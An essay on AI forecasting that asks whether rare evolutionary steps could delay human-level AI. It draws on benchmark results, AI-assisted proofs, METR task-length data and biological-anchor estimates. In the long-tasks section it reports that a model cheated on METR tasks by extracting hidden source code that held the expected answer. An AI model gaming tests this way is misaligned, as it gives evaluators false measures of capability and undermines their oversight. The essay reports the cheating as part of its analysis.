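The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because it is the same for all of them. The other harness is closer to how people play, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark. A hand-made harness once raised an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model scored zero on an unfamiliar one.

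Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned the games into logical rules and developed its own shorthand for keeping track of them. Berwick and Chomsky believed that the first benefit of Merge was better private thought, and Astra's shorthand appears to serve a similar purpose.

It is still unclear how unfamiliar the games were. Developers of recent models knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 during training and could have used thousands of similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a check on a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less in these games than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unusual way. The same check on Astra would be informative. Still, most of the evidence that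 ARC-AGI-3 provided in March for an algorithm that humans have and models lack was gone by September.

### Research mathematics

A language model cannot copy a proof of an open problem, because nobody has written one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that agents running an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing maths problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the agents solved about 9% of a set of 4,000, and that the company has not said which problems they failed to solve. Only 127 solutions came with computer code that verifies the logic, so mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them.

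A more famous result followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations of Lean specialists certified it the next day, after running several independent checkers.

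In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a chain of transformations that could replace a technique missing for whole numbers, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in some of the mathematics involved. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands the proof yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

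These results are strong evidence that systems trained on human text can do more than recombine what people already know. Mathematics also relies heavily on handling nested symbols and relations between relations, which Chomsky and Penn consider uniquely human abilities. If those abilities need a rare algorithm, either the models have acquired something equivalent or research mathematics does not require it.

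But mathematics is unusually well suited to machines because, unlike in most human work, a checker can verify whether a result is correct. A system can therefore practise writing proofs on its own and discard the failures. A person or company has also usually chosen the problem.

### Long tasks and independent research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. Using a set of mostly software tasks, it estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours and 49 minutes for a model from late 2025, but only 27 minutes for success four times in five.

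We can compare this gap with what a constant risk of failure would produce. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task, its chance of success would fall exponentially with length:

length at 80% success ÷ length at 50% success = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

If errors built up at a constant rate over time, a model that completes half of tasks lasting 4 hours and 49 minutes would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 93 minutes. The measured length for 80% is 27 minutes, less than a third of that, so a steady buildup of errors does not explain the pattern. Opus 4.5 seems to have failed at some short tasks while completing some very long ones, so how long a task takes people is a poor guide to which tasks the model will fail.

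Newer models are more capable but harder to assess. METR (2026) could not give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how it counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model tested in the same way. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as rapidly improving and harder to measure.

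In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them all, mistakes have minor consequences, and none of them involves working with others. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on such tests with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real work, and that the length of task they could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

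The clearest evidence on whether models can do AI research independently comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but the models mainly served as assistants while people controlled the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarising METR's view that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

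Even the estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

### What a sceptic can still say

Someone who believes in a late hard step can point to three weaknesses of language models. They need far more data than people do. They do not keep learning as people do. A harness that preserves reasoning helps within one game, but does not give a model the lasting skill a person gains from years in a job. The models also remain unreliable in ways that require people to supervise them.

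These weaknesses probably have little to do with the step from apes to humans, since even crows and honeybees learn quickly and throughout their lives. The abilities in which humans most clearly surpass other apes, such as grammar and mathematics, are among those that machines have acquired most fully. We would expect this from Moravec's explanation of his paradox.

Efficient language learning is an exception, because no ape can learn language from any amount of data. The sceptic's best remaining candidate for a hard step is therefore whatever lets a child learn to talk sensibly about the world from so few words, together with the judgment that lets an adult choose what is worth working on. BabyLM has weakened the case for grammar but has barely affected the case for these other abilities.

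Future results could count heavily against this view. If AI systems chose their own research questions and pursued them for months without human correction, it would be hard to name an important human ability that still needed an undiscovered algorithm. The evidence would be even stronger if a network learned to reason as well as a competent adult from only as much language as a child encounters, because neither the amount of text nor the knowledge in it could explain the result.

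The opposite view, that engineers face no such obstacle, would be less plausible if AI progress stopped at tasks that a computer can check or that people have described in detail. A plateau of a year or two could have ordinary causes, such as a shortage of suitable training tasks. A plateau that lasted through large increases in computing power and several new designs would suggest that the systems lacked something needed for other tasks.

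None of these results would settle whether the step was hard for evolution. The best evidence would come from networks that have never seen human language. If they regularly invented nested grammar in many different simulated worlds, a rare mental mechanism would be a much less likely explanation for why only humans have language. Repeated failure would be evidence for a rare mechanism, but only weak evidence unless the simulated worlds gave the networks as much to talk about as our ancestors had.

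## What a hard step would do to an estimate of AI difficulty

A forecaster can turn these judgments into numbers by estimating three things for each candidate step. The first is the probability that the step was hard for evolution. The second is the probability that, if it was, engineers have to solve the problem anew instead of skipping it or copying evolution's solution. The third is how many years that would take them. Multiplying the three estimates gives the average delay that the step adds. The figures in this table only illustrate the method, since nobody has measured any of them.

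| Step | Chance that it was hard | Chance that engineers must solve it anew, if it was | Delay if they must | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 60% | 0% | – | 0 |
| Complex cells and sex | 40% | 0% | – | 0 |
| Oxygen, bodies and fire | 30% | 0% | – | 0 |
| Neurons and learning | 10% | 20% | 50 years | 1.0 year |
| Ape-to-human change | 20% | 30% | 50 years | 3.0 years |
| Language | 20% | 10% | 30 years | 0.6 years |

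Some rows are zero because AI developers do not need cells and already have air, hands and furnaces. Artificial networks can learn, so neurons are an obstacle only if animals inherited some useful feature that engineers have overlooked. The last two rows are set at 30% and 10% to account for what language models can already do. The table leaves out problems that were easy for evolution but may still take engineers a long time.

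The average delays add up to 4.6 years. If biologists proved that the origin of life was hard, the 60% in the first row would become 100%, but the total would still be 4.6 years. If they found reasons to raise the ape-to-human figure from 20% to 40%, the total would rise to 7.6 years. Someone who accepts Baum's argument that the genome already held part of the answer might replace the first zero with 2% and assume a delay of 50 years. Proving that the origin of life was hard would then add only 0.4 years.

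Nobody should expect a delay of 4.6 years, however. Either there is no obstacle, or there is one and it costs decades. The timing of evolution makes it unlikely that the last two steps were both hard, so we can treat them as alternatives:

chance of at least one obstacle = 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.06 − 0.02) ≈ 10%

Consider a forecaster who gives AI a 60% chance of arriving within 20 years if there is no obstacle and a 10% chance if there is one. She thinks an obstacle is about 10% likely, so her overall forecast is 55%. Doubling her probability that the ape-to-human transition was a hard step would lower the forecast to 52%, while becoming certain that the origin of life was one would leave it at 55%.

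The delays are the least certain part of the table, because a step's odds of success in evolution do not translate into years of engineering. If the delay in the ape-to-human row were 500 years instead of 50, the average total would rise to about 32 years, but the forecast for the next 20 years would hardly change. So the chance that an obstacle exists is more informative than the average delay.

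### The cost of repeating evolution

Engineers who could not design a mind might still evolve one on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for this, 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second for a run lasting one year, comes from multiplying three numbers:

operations per second = neurons alive at one time × speed-up × operations per second for each neuron

For the first number, Shulman and Bostrom start with the world's 10^19 insects. Giving each of them the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24, and they add a factor of ten for all other animals, which makes 10^25. (Before farming, all the human brains in the world together had fewer than 10^18.) The speed-up is 10^9, because the computer has to get through a billion years in one. The third number depends on how much detail the simulation needs:

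| What the simulation models | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations per second for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Realistic neurons with many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

The upper end agrees with the published range, but the lower end comes out at 10^34, a thousand times the published figure of 10^31. Using only insects, with a thousand neurons each, would give 10^31, but the paper gives a total of 10^25 neurons. The higher figure also fits better with the paper's remark that a century of hardware progress would not close the gap. Computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, getting from the 10^16 operations per second of the best machine in 2012 to 10^31 would take almost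 exactly a century, and reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

The estimate covers only nervous systems. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) puts the total for human evolution closer to 10^50 operations if copying genes and building proteins in each cell counts as computing. Engineers can leave out this cellular work for the same reason they can ignore a hard cellular step.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She made several estimates, most of them based on a biological quantity, and gave each a weight:

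| Basis of the estimate | Operations in total (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| A network of roughly brain size that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| A network of roughly brain size that gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
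| A network of roughly brain size that gets feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| What all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The sixth row is the evolution anchor. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 tiny worms were alive at any time, each performing 10,000 operations per second, or 10^25 per second in total. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 operations overall. Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates for a year-long run, and a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds. The corrected lower end of their range is therefore 3 × 10^41 operations, close to Cotra's total.

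The agreement is partly accidental, because Cotra left out insects. She allowed about one operation per second for each connection between a worm's neurons. A fruit fly's brain has some 50 million connections, so at that rate 10^19 insects with brains that size would perform about 50 times as many operations as the worms. Most insects have smaller brains, but the total could easily be ten times too low. Simulating the animals' world would take further computation. If the world received as many operations as the brains in it, only 10,000 per second would be available to simulate each worm's soil, food and neighbours.

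Other considerations make the anchor too high. Cotra points out that the number of animals depends on how many a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search needs. Survival also depends heavily on luck, and an artificial test could measure ability with less noise. Her best evidence is AlphaStar, a program that learned the video game *StarCraft II* using about 10^23 operations. She estimates that the world's nervous systems perform more operations than that in a second, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the first animals with neurons.

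### If evolution on Earth was lucky

Cotra's anchor counts the computation that took place on one planet where evolution succeeded. If some step in the evolution of brains succeeds on only a fraction p of planets, engineers who blindly repeat the process will need about 1/p simulated planets on average:

cost of blind repetition ≈ cost of one planet ÷ p

Cotra estimates that simulating evolution on one planet would take 10^41 operations. If a step in the evolution of brains succeeds on only one planet in a thousand, the estimate rises to 10^44, and if it succeeds on one in a trillion, to 10^53. If the unlikely step was instead the origin of complex cells, the estimate stays at 10^41, because the simulation starts from an animal that already has such cells and neurons.

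Because of the observer selection effect, the fact that we evolved cannot rule out a very small p unless we accept the self-indication assumption. The comparison with AlphaStar does not rule it out either. Cotra uses that comparison with other evidence that machines can recognise objects and control movement, but these abilities evolved in many lineages, so they probably did not depend on a rare step. She gives a 10% probability that training would need more computation than her evolution anchor, and thinks 25% would also be defensible. A small p is one reason to choose the higher figure.

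But engineers could save the simulation just before a difficult step and rerun it from there. Suppose evolution takes 600 million simulated years to get from the first nervous systems to humans, and the human step has one chance in a thousand of happening in the last 20 million. Each rerun of that period takes a thirtieth of the computation of the full run, so a thousand reruns take about 3 × 10^42 operations, instead of 10^44 for a thousand full runs. Simulating only the apes would take far less. A million apes with 30 billion neurons each have 3 × 10^16 neurons in total, about three billionths of Shulman and Bostrom's total for all animals. A million failed attempts would add almost nothing to the computation needed, provided that the engineers recognised the precursor stage and could simulate a suitable world for the apes with little computation.

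Engineers could not make this saving if the luck lay in the architecture of an early nervous system. A bad architecture might look as promising as a good one until brains stopped improving, hundreds of millions of simulated years later. Each attempt would then take nearly as much computation as a full run, and the need for repeated attempts would increase the total by almost the whole factor of 1/p.

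The correction applies only to blind search. A company that trains a network on human text does not need 1/p times as much search to get language, however lucky our ancestors were to evolve it, because the text comes from a planet where language had already evolved.

### How much warning to expect

As Shulman warned, if the hard steps came early, AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee may arrive only shortly before human-level AI. Our lineage split from that of chimpanzees six million years ago, about 1% of the time that nervous systems have existed. A 50-year project that advanced at the same relative pace would build the equivalent of our last common ancestor with chimpanzees six months before the equivalent of a human.

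If there was a hard step between apes and humans, and engineers had to solve it anew, AI would stay at the level of a clever animal for longer while they looked for the missing algorithm. But the plateau could end abruptly, because companies would have kept building data centres in the meantime, and whoever found the algorithm could run it on a large scale at once. A long plateau would therefore be weak evidence that human-level AI was still far off.

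Both scenarios assume that AI passes through the levels of animal intelligence in order, but it has not. By Cotra's estimate, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. Some could already write grammatical English, which no mouse or ape can do, though none could have survived on its own as a mouse does. Someone waiting for AI to match a chimpanzee before expecting it to use language would have had no warning of language models.

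Shulman's suggestion is still a useful caution against being reassured when an AI system lacks an ability that every mouse has. That gap does not mean the system is hundreds of millions of years of evolution away from doing research or engineering. More useful warning signs are changes in what AI systems can do in practice, such as how long they can work without correction and how much of AI research they carry out.

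### Weighing biology against the record of AI

Forecasters who used biological anchors have mostly changed their minds because of evidence about AI. Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040 within two years of her report (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that her January forecasts about software engineering already seemed much too conservative in March.

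*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the original error to progress in algorithms. Cotra's report and a later model by Tom Davidson implied that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 50,000. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for human-level AI.

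The evolution anchor had little to do with the error. The post reports that the forecast barely changes if one drops every anchor except the one based on a human brain that plans over hours to days. (The post gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 operations, while Cotra's report gives 10^41.) This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about the biology. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that modest changes to the inputs can shift the date by decades.

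Newer forecasts rely more on direct measurements. AI Futures' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combines three methods, including extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete and how much it speeds up programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) raises its author's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He made the change after seeing models complete very large programming tasks.

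The illustrative table suggests how much weight to give evidence from biology and from AI. Findings in biology can change the first column, the chance that a step was hard. Progress in AI changes the second, the chance that engineers must solve it anew. In 2012, when no program could write a coherent page, a reasonable person might have put 80% in the second column for both the ape-to-human change and language, and 50% for neurons and learning. With the rest of the table unchanged, the chance of at least one obstacle would have been 35%. The table now puts it at 10%, and none of that drop comes from new discoveries about evolution.

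The remaining biological uncertainty has a smaller effect. A forecaster who starts with even odds that the ape-to-human change was hard can end up anywhere from 2% to 50% after considering how quickly it happened, depending on which starting date she uses and whether she accepts the objection about hindsight. With the other figures in the table unchanged, the chance of an obstacle then ranges from about 5% to 19%. Direct evidence should therefore count for more, but the success of language models has already lowered the second column, so using it again to lower the result would count it twice.

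Direct evidence is weakest for abilities that are hard to test, such as choosing a worthwhile research problem or learning a job over several years. A forecaster has more reason to consult biology about these abilities, but will find only rough guidance there. Crows and octopuses make it unlikely that lifelong learning depends on a rare algorithm, but no animal provides similar evidence about scientific judgment. If AI systems improved for years at everything except judgment, the forecaster would have to raise the 30% in the ape-to-human row, and whether that step was hard would again matter a great deal.
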